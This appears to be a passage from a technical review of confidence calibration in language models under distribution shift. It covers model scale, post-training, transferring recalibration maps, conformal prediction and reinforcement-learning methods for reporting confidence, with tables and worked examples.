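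Four years later, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested a newer generation of image models and found a different pattern. These models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photos. On a newly collected version of the test set, their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of older models rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. Shift made both generations more confident relative to their accuracy, which cancelled part of the newer models' underconfidence. Their lower ECE therefore doesn't mean that they handle unfamiliar images better than familiar ones. When Hekler and colleagues removed one newer model's underconfidence with temperature scaling, its ECE on the most heavily damaged images was 3.4 points higher than without scaling.

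The ranking of designs did not carry over to specialist data either. Some of the best-calibrated models in the 2021 study were transformers, the design that language models use. But on four biomedical image datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, an older design, were better calibrated than transformers in both generations.

The best-known evidence that calibration improves with scale comes from Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested four models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. All four had only been pretrained. On BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, multiple-choice calibration improved with size in almost all cases. The largest model was also well calibrated on LogiQA, a logic test that was difficult for it.

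These tests posed new tasks in a favourable format, in which the model saw lettered options and gave a probability for each letter. Calibration improved further when the prompt included five solved examples, but those came from the same task as the question, which made the task less unfamiliar. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and showing it 20 examples did not help. Kim and Kang found that scale also failed to remove the effect of prompt wording on token probability, described earlier, which persisted in every larger model they tested, up to 72 billion parameters.

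Chen and colleagues attribute the conflicting results on size to task difficulty. BIG-bench was hard enough that larger models kept gaining accuracy, which closed the gap with their confidence. On an easier topic-classification task, accuracy had already levelled off, so larger models gained only confidence and their ECE rose. Larger models were also consistently more confident in their wrong answers, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that models do not learn calibration through scale. But this pattern could appear even if the models were perfectly calibrated. If one perfectly calibrated model gives every answer 60% confidence and another gives every answer 90%, the second is more accurate, but it is also more confident in its wrong answers because it cannot tell which ones they are.

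For open-ended text, the benefit of scale seems small. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's average uncertainty about the next token with how badly it predicts real text. This is a different property from confidence in an answer. The mismatch shrank so slowly with scale that reducing it tenfold would take roughly a ten-billion-fold increase in scale, though it shrank faster for code.

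### What post-training changes

Most people use post-trained models rather than the pretrained ones in the Anthropic study. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Post-training raised ECE by 13.1 points on average, and putting the question in chat format added another 2.7, even though both changes improved accuracy. The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's.

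The six models are three pairs, each from a single family, so they also provide a recent comparison of model sizes. However, MMLU is a standard test, not a controlled distribution shift.

| Model | ECE, pretrained only | ECE, post-trained in chat format | Error rate, post-trained in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 6.6% | 16.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5.7% | 10.9% | 20.7% |
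| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4.3% | 24.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 4.0% | 13.7% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 6.2% | 42.1% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 10.3% | 24.5% | 25.5% |

Among the pretrained models, the larger one was slightly better calibrated in two families and worse in the third. After post-training, the larger model had a much lower ECE in every family, but its error rate fell in nearly the same proportion. ECE was about 54% of the error rate in the smaller Llama model and 53% in the larger one. In both Gemma models the two numbers were almost equal, which is what near-certainty about every answer would produce. Only Qwen3 showed some improvement beyond its gain in accuracy, from 89% to 82%. (The comparison is rough, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their ECE as covering the probabilities of all four options and not only the chosen one.)

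### Accuracy or better knowledge of limits

A larger model can be better calibrated than a smaller one even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a small model and a large one both give 95% confidence to every answer. If the small model is right 60% of the time and the large one 85%, the small model is overconfident by 35 points and the large one by 10. Yet both have an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. On a subject where the large model is right only 60% of the time, it would also be overconfident by 35 points.

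One way to separate the two explanations is to compare models at equal accuracy, for example by giving the larger model a harder dataset chosen in advance. If the larger model still has lower ECE, accuracy cannot be the reason. The results for BERT and ESIM on HellaSWAG happen to come close to such a comparison. Minderer and colleagues instead adjusted for accuracy statistically, fitting a line that predicts each model's Brier score from its error rate and examining the residuals. Families of image models still differed, so design did matter beyond accuracy, but this does not show that size has an effect of its own.

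Another test is whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy on harder data. The fine-tuned Llama3-8B failed this test. The Anthropic models may have passed, since Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across BIG-bench tasks. If those models had been equally confident on every task, ECE should have been highest on the tasks where they were least accurate. But some tasks contain few questions, and the resulting noise in ECE could have hidden a weak correlation.

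AUROC on the target data would help show how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor of whether the model knows an answer. They report that its AUROC on new tasks rose with model size, even though its calibration there was often poor. The most informative experiment would compare AUROC and ECE across several sizes of one model family, with the same pretraining data and post-training, on familiar and unfamiliar questions of equal difficulty. None of the studies above does all of this. Their results support a role for pretraining, but most of the apparent benefit of scale in post-trained language models could come from higher accuracy alone.

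## Experiments that reuse recalibration and coverage guarantees on new data

Recalibration works on models of any size, but it requires questions with known answers, which people who bring a model to a new subject often lack. They could reuse a correction fitted on a subject where answers are available. Another option is conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. In their standard forms, both methods assume that the new data resemble the data used to fit them.

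Most transfer tests use several datasets and apply the correction fitted on each one to all the others, so four datasets give twelve transfers. Comparing the transferred correction with the model's raw confidence on the target dataset shows whether it helps, and comparing it with a correction fitted on the target shows how much calibration is lost in the transfer.

### Why transfer can help in one direction only

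A recalibration map takes a raw confidence and returns a corrected one. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number. Platt scaling has two, a and b, and turns a raw confidence c into

corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × ln(c ÷ (1 − c)) − b))

Histogram binning replaces each confidence score with the fraction of correct answers in its bin. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as raw confidence rises. All four methods estimate how often the source answers at each confidence level were correct.

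Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and it is right on 85% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. A recalibration map fitted on the easy questions changes 0.9 to 0.85, which cuts the calibration error on the hard questions from 0.30 to 0.25. A map fitted on the hard questions changes 0.9 to 0.60, which raises the error on the easy questions from 0.05 to 0.25. Both transfers end with an error of 0.25, the difference between the two accuracies, and the first is an improvement only because the hard questions started with a larger error.

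More generally, a recalibration map fitted on one dataset helps on another at a given confidence level if the model's accuracy at that level on the first dataset is closer to its accuracy on the second than the raw confidence is. If the model is overconfident on both datasets, a map from the easier one always helps, though perhaps very little. A map from the harder one may overcorrect, but it can still help when the model is badly overconfident on both. For example, if the model were 90% confident but right on only 70% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, the map from the hard questions would cut the error on the easy ones from 0.20 to 0.10.

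### Easier and harder arithmetic

In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found this asymmetry in school mathematics. They used GSM8K, a set of word problems, and GSMHard, a version with larger numbers. Accuracy fell from 82.4% on GSM8K to 35.0% on GSMHard for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 93.8% to 70.1% for Qwen3-4B. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. The table gives ECE on each test set with no correction, with a map fitted on the same dataset, and with a map fitted on the other.

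| Model and test set | No correction | Isotonic, same dataset | Isotonic, other dataset | Temperature, same dataset | Temperature, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 16.6% | 5.6% | 35.5% | 8.0% | 37.9% |
| Llama, GSMHard | 62.2% | 6.4% | 41.3% | 9.1% | 53.9% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 6.2% | 1.9% | 30.4% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| Qwen, GSMHard | 29.8% | 7.7% | 26.4% | 13.1% | 24.4% |

Recalibration maps from GSM8K reduced the error on GSMHard in all four cases, but most of it remained. Maps from GSMHard made GSM8K worse in three of four cases.

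The simple example explains the isotonic results quite well. If all the raw error is overconfidence, both models must have had an average confidence between 97% and 100% on both datasets. With so little variation in confidence, a recalibration map can do little more than replace it with the accuracy on the source dataset. The error after a transfer should then be close to the difference in accuracy between the datasets, which is 47 points for Llama and 24 for Qwen. The actual errors were 41 and 36 points for Llama, and 26 and 30 for Qwen.

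Recalibration maps can fail even more badly when they are fitted on one model and applied to another. On GSM8K, the best temperature was 1.82 for Llama and 3.90 for Qwen. Applying Qwen's temperature to Llama raised Llama's ECE from 16.6% to 82.4%, which is exactly Llama's accuracy, so its confidence must have fallen close to zero. Temperature scaling changes the scores of every token in the vocabulary, and a temperature that is too high can spread the probability over thousands of tokens. Qwen's isotonic map lowered Llama's confidence to about 20%, probably because Llama's typical confidence of 99% is unusually low for Qwen.

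The same fault can also lower ECE. On GSMHard, applying Qwen's temperature to Llama cut Llama's ECE from 62.2% to 30.4%, which Ma and colleagues count as an improvement. But Llama answered 35.0% of those questions correctly, so its average confidence had fallen to about 5%. It had gone from severely overconfident to severely underconfident, and its ECE was lower only because most of its answers were wrong.

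### Transfer between sets of factual questions

Corrections often transfer better between sets of factual questions. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to turn a single uncertainty score into a probability that the answer is right. They did this separately for ten scores, including token probability, stated confidence and measures of answer consistency. They tested transfer with Ministral-3-8B on TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA, which covers mostly obscure people and things. The table gives ECE averaged over the ten scores.

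| Map fitted on | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.1% | 33.1% | 35.3% |
| TriviaQA | 9.6% | 13.3% | 26.0% |
| SciQ | 12.6% | 6.5% | 16.7% |
| PopQA | 20.6% | 18.8% | 13.8% |

All six transfers reduced average ECE, by a mean of 13.9 points, compared with 21.9 points for maps fitted on the target. But the uncorrected scores were a weak baseline, because some of them were never meant as probabilities. One of these, CoE-R, measures how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer.

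The maps fitted on SciQ also made the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on PopQA, lowering average AUROC by 6 points. Unlike an isotonic map, the neural network used here can reverse the order of the answers. On SciQ, CoE-R had an AUROC of 0.349, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. The map fitted on SciQ raised this to 0.651, exactly what reversing the order would give. On PopQA, CoE-R already ranked answers in the right direction, with an AUROC of 0.724. Reversing the order there would give 0.276, which alone would lower the average over ten scores by 4.5 points.

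Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, also found that every transfer helped. They fitted Platt maps for five models on MMLU, on the reading test SQuAD 2.0 and on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Another language model then rewrote each answer with hedging phrases to match its corrected confidence, and three more models judged how confident the new wording sounded. The table shows the relative reduction in ECE when confidence came from agreement among 20 sampled answers.

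| Map fitted on | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

The TruthfulQA map worked better on MMLU than MMLU's own map did. Yeh and colleagues explain that a dataset with a weak tendency towards miscalibration may not provide enough signal to fit a good correction, so a map from a dataset with a stronger tendency in the same direction can do better. The rewriting step may also matter, because they fitted the maps to numbers but measured calibration in words. A map that overcorrects the numbers could make up for hedges that still sound too confident.

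These results suggest that reusing a correction from another dataset is usually better than using none when the datasets have similar problems, but much riskier when they don't.

### When a borrowed map makes things worse

In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) tested all twelve transfers among four datasets on which Qwen3-8B's accuracy differed widely. The model was right on 83% of MMLU, 75% of the harder MMLU-Pro, 62% of TriviaQA and 21% of PopQA. To get a raw confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". Each cell in the table gives two Brier scores, the first for histogram binning and the second for a correction that also uses the model's written reasoning.

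| Correction fitted on | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| MMLU | 0.137, 0.113 | 0.187, 0.147 | 0.259, 0.184 | 0.464, 0.245 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.142, 0.118 | 0.184, 0.141 | 0.247, 0.174 | 0.437, 0.203 |
| TriviaQA | 0.195, 0.128 | 0.255, 0.164 | 0.209, 0.164 | 0.242, 0.159 |
| PopQA | 0.439, 0.240 | 0.461, 0.323 | 0.319, 0.208 | 0.148, 0.125 |

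Histogram binning was worse than no correction in five of the twelve transfers, all of which involved PopQA. The binned maps largely reflected the overall accuracy of the source. On MMLU, giving every answer a confidence of 0.833 would produce a Brier score of 0.139, almost the same as the 0.137 from binning.

The map fitted on MMLU made confidence worse on PopQA, even though the transfer went from easy questions to hard ones. If the model had given every MMLU answer a confidence of 1, its Brier score would have been 0.167, the share of wrong answers. The actual score was 0.233, so the model must have given low confidence to many right answers. A map fitted on MMLU would raise those low values, which makes confidence worse on PopQA, where most answers are wrong. The rule that maps fitted on easy questions help on hard ones therefore applies only when the model is overconfident on both.

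Even a map fitted without correct answers can fail in this way. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* samples two answers to each source question and records whether they agree. It then uses isotonic regression to predict the rate of agreement from token probability, and takes that prediction as the confidence. When source and target questions came from the same mathematics dataset, average ECE fell from 10.2% to 4.5%. With a map transferred between GSM8K and PolyMath, a multilingual mathematics set, ECE was 14.0%, compared with 10.1% for raw token probability. One of the nine models answered 87% of GSM8K questions correctly but only 46% of PolyMath questions, so differences in accuracy may again partly explain the failure.

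This method's confidence provably approaches the model's true rate of agreement as the number of source questions grows, whatever their distribution, but the guarantee doesn't hold under distribution shift. Even without a shift, it covers only agreement, and a model can agree with itself on a wrong answer. The proved bound on the gap between confidence and agreement also shrinks slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of questions, so halving it takes at least 64 times as many questions.

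### What transfers better

The second correction in the Fedorova table did much better than plain binning. Another language model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or seriously considered two different answers. Fedorova and colleagues then used multicalibration, described earlier, to adjust the confidence within the groups defined by those answers. The adjusted confidence was better than the raw confidence in every transfer but one of the twelve, PopQA to MMLU, where the Brier score rose from 0.233 to 0.240.

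Groups based on the question's topic transferred less well, and in three cases they made the Brier score worse than no correction did. A topic found in MMLU may have no match in PopQA, whereas visible doubt could mean much the same in both. Srey and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested CUE, which adds text features to the uncertainty score. Those features raised AUROC by an average of 7.3 points when the source and target were the same dataset, but gave no advantage on new datasets.

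Even the reasoning-based correction depended on source accuracy. Its Brier score was 0.245 after the transfer from MMLU to PopQA. Giving every PopQA answer a confidence of 0.21 would have scored better, at 0.166, but choosing that number would have required already knowing the model's accuracy on PopQA.

The binary-agreement method also improved when it learned a score from the model's internal state rather than relying on token probability alone. This version had an ECE of 9.5% after the mathematics transfers, slightly better than raw token probability. On factual questions from SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, its ECE was 15.7%, compared with 18.0% for the token-probability version and 29.0% with no correction. Sampling 100 answers to each target question and measuring how many agreed took a lot of computation but required no transfer, and gave an ECE of 3.5% in mathematics and 14.1% on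 the factual questions.

If someone can check a few target answers, fitting a new map to them may work better than borrowing one from another dataset. Ma and colleagues found that 50 examples were often enough for a large improvement. Fewer were enough on GSMHard, because a small sample of hard questions contains more of the confident mistakes that the map needs to correct. With eight labelled questions, Srey and colleagues reduced average ECE by 12.3 points on TriviaQA and 18.7 on SciQ. Maps borrowed from the other datasets reduced it by 6.5 to 14.5 points on TriviaQA and 14.4 to 19.8 on SciQ. Eight labels were too few to preserve the ranking on TriviaQA, where AUROC fell by 7.4 points, but with 32 labels it fell by less than 1 point.

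Multi-domain temperature scaling is meant to adapt to the target domain without any labels from it. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fit a separate temperature for each source domain, then train a regression that predicts the temperature for a new input from the model's internal features. In the easy-and-hard example, this could lower the confidence further when a question looks hard. But the source domains must already capture the shift, which here means including both easy and hard questions. Fitting one temperature per language has a similar limit, because it gives no temperature for a language that was left out.

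The image study by Roschewitz and colleagues suggests an easier approach, which is to fit the correction with a small amount of data unrelated to the task. Across eight classification tasks, corrections fitted this way held up best under shift. Since none of the model's labels is right for an unrelated image, fitting on such images can make the correction lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Methods designed specifically for distribution shift were not necessarily much better than simpler ones. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on the original data.

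### Conformal prediction on one question

Recalibration is meant to make a single confidence score accurate. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers, with a guarantee that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. For multiple-choice questions and a coverage of 90%, the standard method works as follows.

1. Ask the model 99 source questions with known answers. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer was unlikely.
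2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. With n questions and an allowed miss rate α, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the threshold is 0.80.
3. Ask the new question and keep every option whose score is no higher than the threshold. Here, that means every option with a probability of at least 0.20.

If the model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains A and B. A less certain model tends to return a larger set. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the method works even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

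The proof depends on where the new question ranks. Imagine adding the score of its right option to the other 99. If the 100 questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set contains the right answer whenever that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. (Ties can only increase it.)

Under distribution shift, the argument that all ranks are equally likely no longer holds. On a harder subject, the model tends to give right options lower probabilities, so the new score is more likely to be among the ten highest. If 30% of the right options in that subject have a probability below 0.20, coverage is 70%, and this can't be detected from the sets alone.

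Under a shift, coverage can fall by no more than the total variation distance between the distributions of source and target scores, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If that distance is 0.05, a method built for 90% coverage still achieves at least 85%. But measuring the distance requires correct answers for the target data, which the user lacks.

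Even if the overall mix doesn't shift, 90% is an average, so coverage could be 95% in one subject and 85% in another.

### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee when the mix of questions changes but the correct answers do not. It uses the importance weights described earlier, which compare how common each kind of question is in the target and in the source. The chance that the new question is any particular one of the 100 is proportional to that question's weight, so the new score is no longer equally likely to have each rank.

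In the earlier example, familiar questions had a weight of 1/3 and unfamiliar ones a weight of 3. Suppose the 99 source questions include 75 familiar and 24 unfamiliar ones, and the new question is unfamiliar. The total weight is 25 + 72 + 3 = 100, so each unfamiliar question has 3% of it. The method sets the threshold at the score where the accumulated weight reaches 90%. Because the new question's score is unknown, the method places its 3% above all the known scores.

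Suppose the ten highest source scores all belong to unfamiliar questions. The standard method leaves nine of them above its threshold. The weighted method can leave only two, because those two and the new question together have 9% of the weight, and a third would raise the total to 12%. The threshold rises from the tenth-highest score to the third-highest, which makes the sets larger.

With the right weights, coverage on the target as a whole is at least 90% however large the shift, but the sets may become too large to be useful. In the earlier case, only 10 of 1,000 source questions are unfamiliar and each has a weight of 90, so a new unfamiliar question would have 8.3% of the total weight. For 95% coverage, at most 5% of the weight can be above the threshold, so the method would have to return every option.

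With the true weights, the method would also return every option for a question unlike anything in the source, because that question's weight would be infinite. In practice, the weights are estimates. If they are too low for unfamiliar questions, the sets can be too small, and the 90% guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also fails if the correct answers change.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts weighting to text by giving more weight to source questions that are closer to the new prompt. On MMLU, the method's coverage was more reliable than the standard method's, especially when the shift was large. Like the question summaries discussed earlier, the method relies on similar questions being about equally difficult in both sets, so it does not by itself provide the exact weights the 2019 theorem needs.

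### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption that source and target data are related. Their method learns from its mistakes as questions arrive one after another. After question t, it updates the miss rate α_t that it uses to build the next set:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ × (α − miss_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a small step size, and miss_t is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which tends to make the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

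The proof needs no probability model of the questions. Adding up all the updates shows that the total number of misses can differ from the desired number by only (α_(T+1) − α_1) ÷ γ, where T is the number of questions. This cannot grow without limit. If α_t falls below 0, the method returns every option and cannot miss, so α_t goes back up. If it rises above 1, the method returns an empty set, which always misses, so α_t comes back down. The average miss rate must therefore satisfy

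|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) ÷ (γ × T)

With α_1 = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.091 after 1,000 questions, so the miss rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 19%. After 10,000 questions, the margin is under 1 percentage point. A larger step size tightens the bound and lets the method react faster, but it makes set sizes less stable.

The guarantee holds under any sequence of shifts, including changes in the correct answers, but it applies only to the long-run average. A method that returned every option nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would meet a 90% guarantee. The guarantee also allows a run of misses just after a sudden change of subject, when the user may need protection most. The adaptive method also needs the correct answer to each question before it can update. That is realistic for forecasts whose outcomes soon become known, but much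 less so when someone asks a language model a question because they have no other way to find the answer.

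## Experiments that train models to report confidence and test them on new subjects

Recalibration corrects a confidence score after the model has produced it. Researchers can instead train the model, or a small predictor attached to it, to estimate whether the model's answers are right. This training also requires questions with known answers, so the estimates may be unreliable on subjects those questions don't cover.

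In the 2022 Anthropic study described earlier, Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output to predict, before the model answered a trivia question, how likely it was to know the answer. The predictor generalized only partly to other tasks, but its estimates rose when the prompt included a relevant document, so it had learned more than which topics were easy.

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions. The model remained moderately calibrated when tested on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers. The training target was GPT-3's accuracy on each type of question, so the model could do well by learning which types it often got wrong, without judging any particular answer.

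### What a trained model learns

Yax and colleagues studied what signal such training produces, using ten open models and five sets of multiple-choice questions. Two sets came from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, and two were computer-generated arithmetic, in each case one with four options and one with ten. The fifth came from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options. The researchers reserved for testing all questions on history, philosophy and computer science in MMLU-Pro, and on ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease in MedMCQA. A model's accuracy on training and test topics differed by an average of 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the question set.

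For each question, the researchers measured the model's accuracy as the probability it gave to the correct option, and its answer consistency with the entropy formula given earlier. In a separate prompt, they showed the model the same question and options and asked how likely it was to be right, without asking for an answer. A linear predictor converted the model's internal state at the end of that prompt into a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained the predictor, along with a small set of weights added to the model, to bring confidence closer to accuracy.

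Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of that rise could come from replacing the written number with a predictor, which was introduced along with the training. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee calibration, because adding 20 points to every confidence would leave the correlation unchanged.

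On most held-out topics, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with answer consistency than with accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on MedMCQA, its confidence on the held-out specialties had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the held-out arithmetic topic, easy multiplication, was similar to the training topics, which included easy addition and harder multiplication.

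To test this explanation, Yax and colleagues ran every trained model on all five question sets. In models trained on arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency on arithmetic questions (by 0.23), but more strongly with consistency on academic and medical questions (by 0.14). In models trained on academic or medical questions, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency on every question set, including arithmetic.

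The same pattern appeared in individual questions. The further a test question was from the nearest training questions, as measured by a separate text-similarity model, the closer confidence was to consistency and the further it was from accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). However, about 62% of the test questions were arithmetic, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between arithmetic and other questions.

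Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. Later, on the academic and medical sets, it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on the held-out topics. The model had learned how well it did on particular questions and closely related ones.

### Why confidently repeated errors go unnoticed

In the earlier example, a model put 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the others. Its answers would be equally consistent whether or not the favoured option was right, so a confidence that depends only on consistency would be the same in both cases. But its accuracy on the question would be 0.97 if the favoured option was right and 0.01 if it was wrong.

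On MedMCQA, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess, although the model's accuracy on many questions was lower than that. An even spread of probabilities can indicate that a model is guessing, but the spread can't show that it is doing worse than guessing.

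Consistency is still useful because a competent model usually repeats right answers. But confidence based on consistency, like confidence from a recalibration map fitted on another subject, will be too high on a new subject where fewer of the consistent answers are right. Yax and colleagues suggest that confidently repeated errors may be impossible to detect from the model alone, since a model can learn a false belief from its training text as firmly as a true one.

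Their evidence covers a narrow setting. All the questions were multiple choice, and the models answered without first reasoning in text. Such reasoning might expose a contradiction in an answer the model would otherwise repeat. The paper reports that the models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters and all ran in a compressed 4-bit form. The experiment also did not test how well raw consistency would have predicted accuracy without any training, which is an important comparison.

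### Lower error from lower confidence

Most of the other training methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to each question and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A common reward is

reward = correct − (correct − confidence)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, its best choice is to state its average accuracy every time. When 80% of the training answers are right, always stating 80% costs an average penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for always stating 100%.

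A model that always reports 80% confidence would also look better calibrated on a new subject than one that always reports 100%. If only half the answers there are right, the first model has an ECE of 30% and the second has an ECE of 50%. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, so the lower ECE does not come from knowing which answers are wrong.

One of the comparison methods in *CALIBER* seems to have taught a model to report about 80% confidence whatever the question. The method is a simplified version of an earlier one, CoCA, that asks for confidence before the model reasons. After training on mathematics, a 30-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 82.8% and an ECE of only 2.3% on new mathematics problems. Accuracy was 61.4% and ECE 19.0% on GPQA (graduate-level science), 62.1% and 18.3% on TriviaQA, and 4.9% and 75.6% on SimpleQA (short factual questions, many of them obscure). Accuracy and ECE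 add up to about 80% on each of these three tests, and a constant confidence of 0.805 reproduces all three reported Brier scores almost exactly. Yet ECE was lower on all these tests than after ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness.

### From mathematics to other subjects

The main method in *CALIBER* trains the model to report confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model predicts the share of its attempts at the question that will succeed. After answering, it predicts how likely that answer is to be right, and the tests use this second number. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) also train the model to report two numbers, one for its confidence in the reasoning and one for its confidence in the answer. During training, low confidence in the reasoning limits confidence in a right answer, and the model receives an extra penalty for high confidence in reasoning that led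 to a wrong answer.

Both methods trained models on mathematics. In the table, "before" means the model's stated confidence before reinforcement learning. The RL-ARC rows are averages over six reasoning and factual tests.

| Model and new test | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 41.9% | 9.3% | 0.584 | 0.585 |
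| CALIBER 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 27.6% | 8.2% | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| CALIBER 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 72.0% | 29.6% | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| CALIBER 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 24.8% | 2.5% | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| CALIBER 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 29.8% | 11.1% | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| CALIBER 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 88.7% | 39.9% | 0.583 | 0.673 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | 47.3% | 49% | 16% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B | 51.6% | 34% | 17% | 0.65 | 0.69 |

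ECE fell sharply in every row, but the AUROC columns show that the reasons differ. On TriviaQA, the larger CALIBER model became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so lower confidence alone can't explain its drop in ECE. The smaller model's AUROC on GPQA did not change. Its Brier score there was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have had if it had always given its average accuracy, 38.2%, as its confidence.

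SimpleQA is the hardest of the three tests because the models get almost everything wrong. If all the calibration error is overconfidence, average confidence was about 35% for the smaller CALIBER model and about 45% for the larger one, though they answered only 5% of the questions correctly. Their confidence fell much less than their accuracy did.

The choice of training target also affected the level of confidence more than the ranking. In a further experiment, *CALIBER* swaps the two targets, training the first number on the single answer and the second on the success rate. ECE was higher with the swapped targets in all six combinations of model and new test. For the larger model on TriviaQA, it was 25.6% instead of 11.1%. AUROC was lower in only four of the six, mostly by small amounts.

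Lee and Lee tested whether their gain came from lower confidence. They shuffled Qwen2.5-7B's confidence scores among its answers, which keeps the same set of scores but removes any link between a score and its answer. On the new subjects, average ECE was 50% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 19% with the shuffled scores and 16% with the real ones. They correctly conclude that a change in the spread of confidence can't explain the whole gain, but about nine tenths of it remained with the shuffled scores.

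Results on individual tests support this reading. After RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 13% on SimpleQA (ECE 43%), 49% on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google (ECE 9%), and 61% on TriviaQA (ECE 4%). If the error on SimpleQA and NQ-Open is all overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 56% and 58% on those tests. On TriviaQA it must have been between 57% and 65%. Confidence therefore hardly varied across the three tests, while accuracy varied by 48 points. The model looks well calibrated on TriviaQA mainly because its accuracy there happens to be close to its usual confidence.

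The results for Qwen3-8B are more encouraging. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.65 on the new subjects before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this to 0.55, while RL-ARC raised it to 0.69. Much of the benefit of rewarding good confidence may therefore come from preserving the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which training for correctness alone would damage. The same may be true of CALIBER, since ordinary reinforcement learning brought both of its models close to chance on GPQA.

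### Fine-tuning for uncertainty

In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) present CALM, a method for lowering a model's confidence. CALM fine-tunes the model on ordinary examples, with the training loss adjusted to make the model's output probabilities more even. They reason that most assistant models are overconfident, so lowering their confidence should bring it closer to their accuracy.

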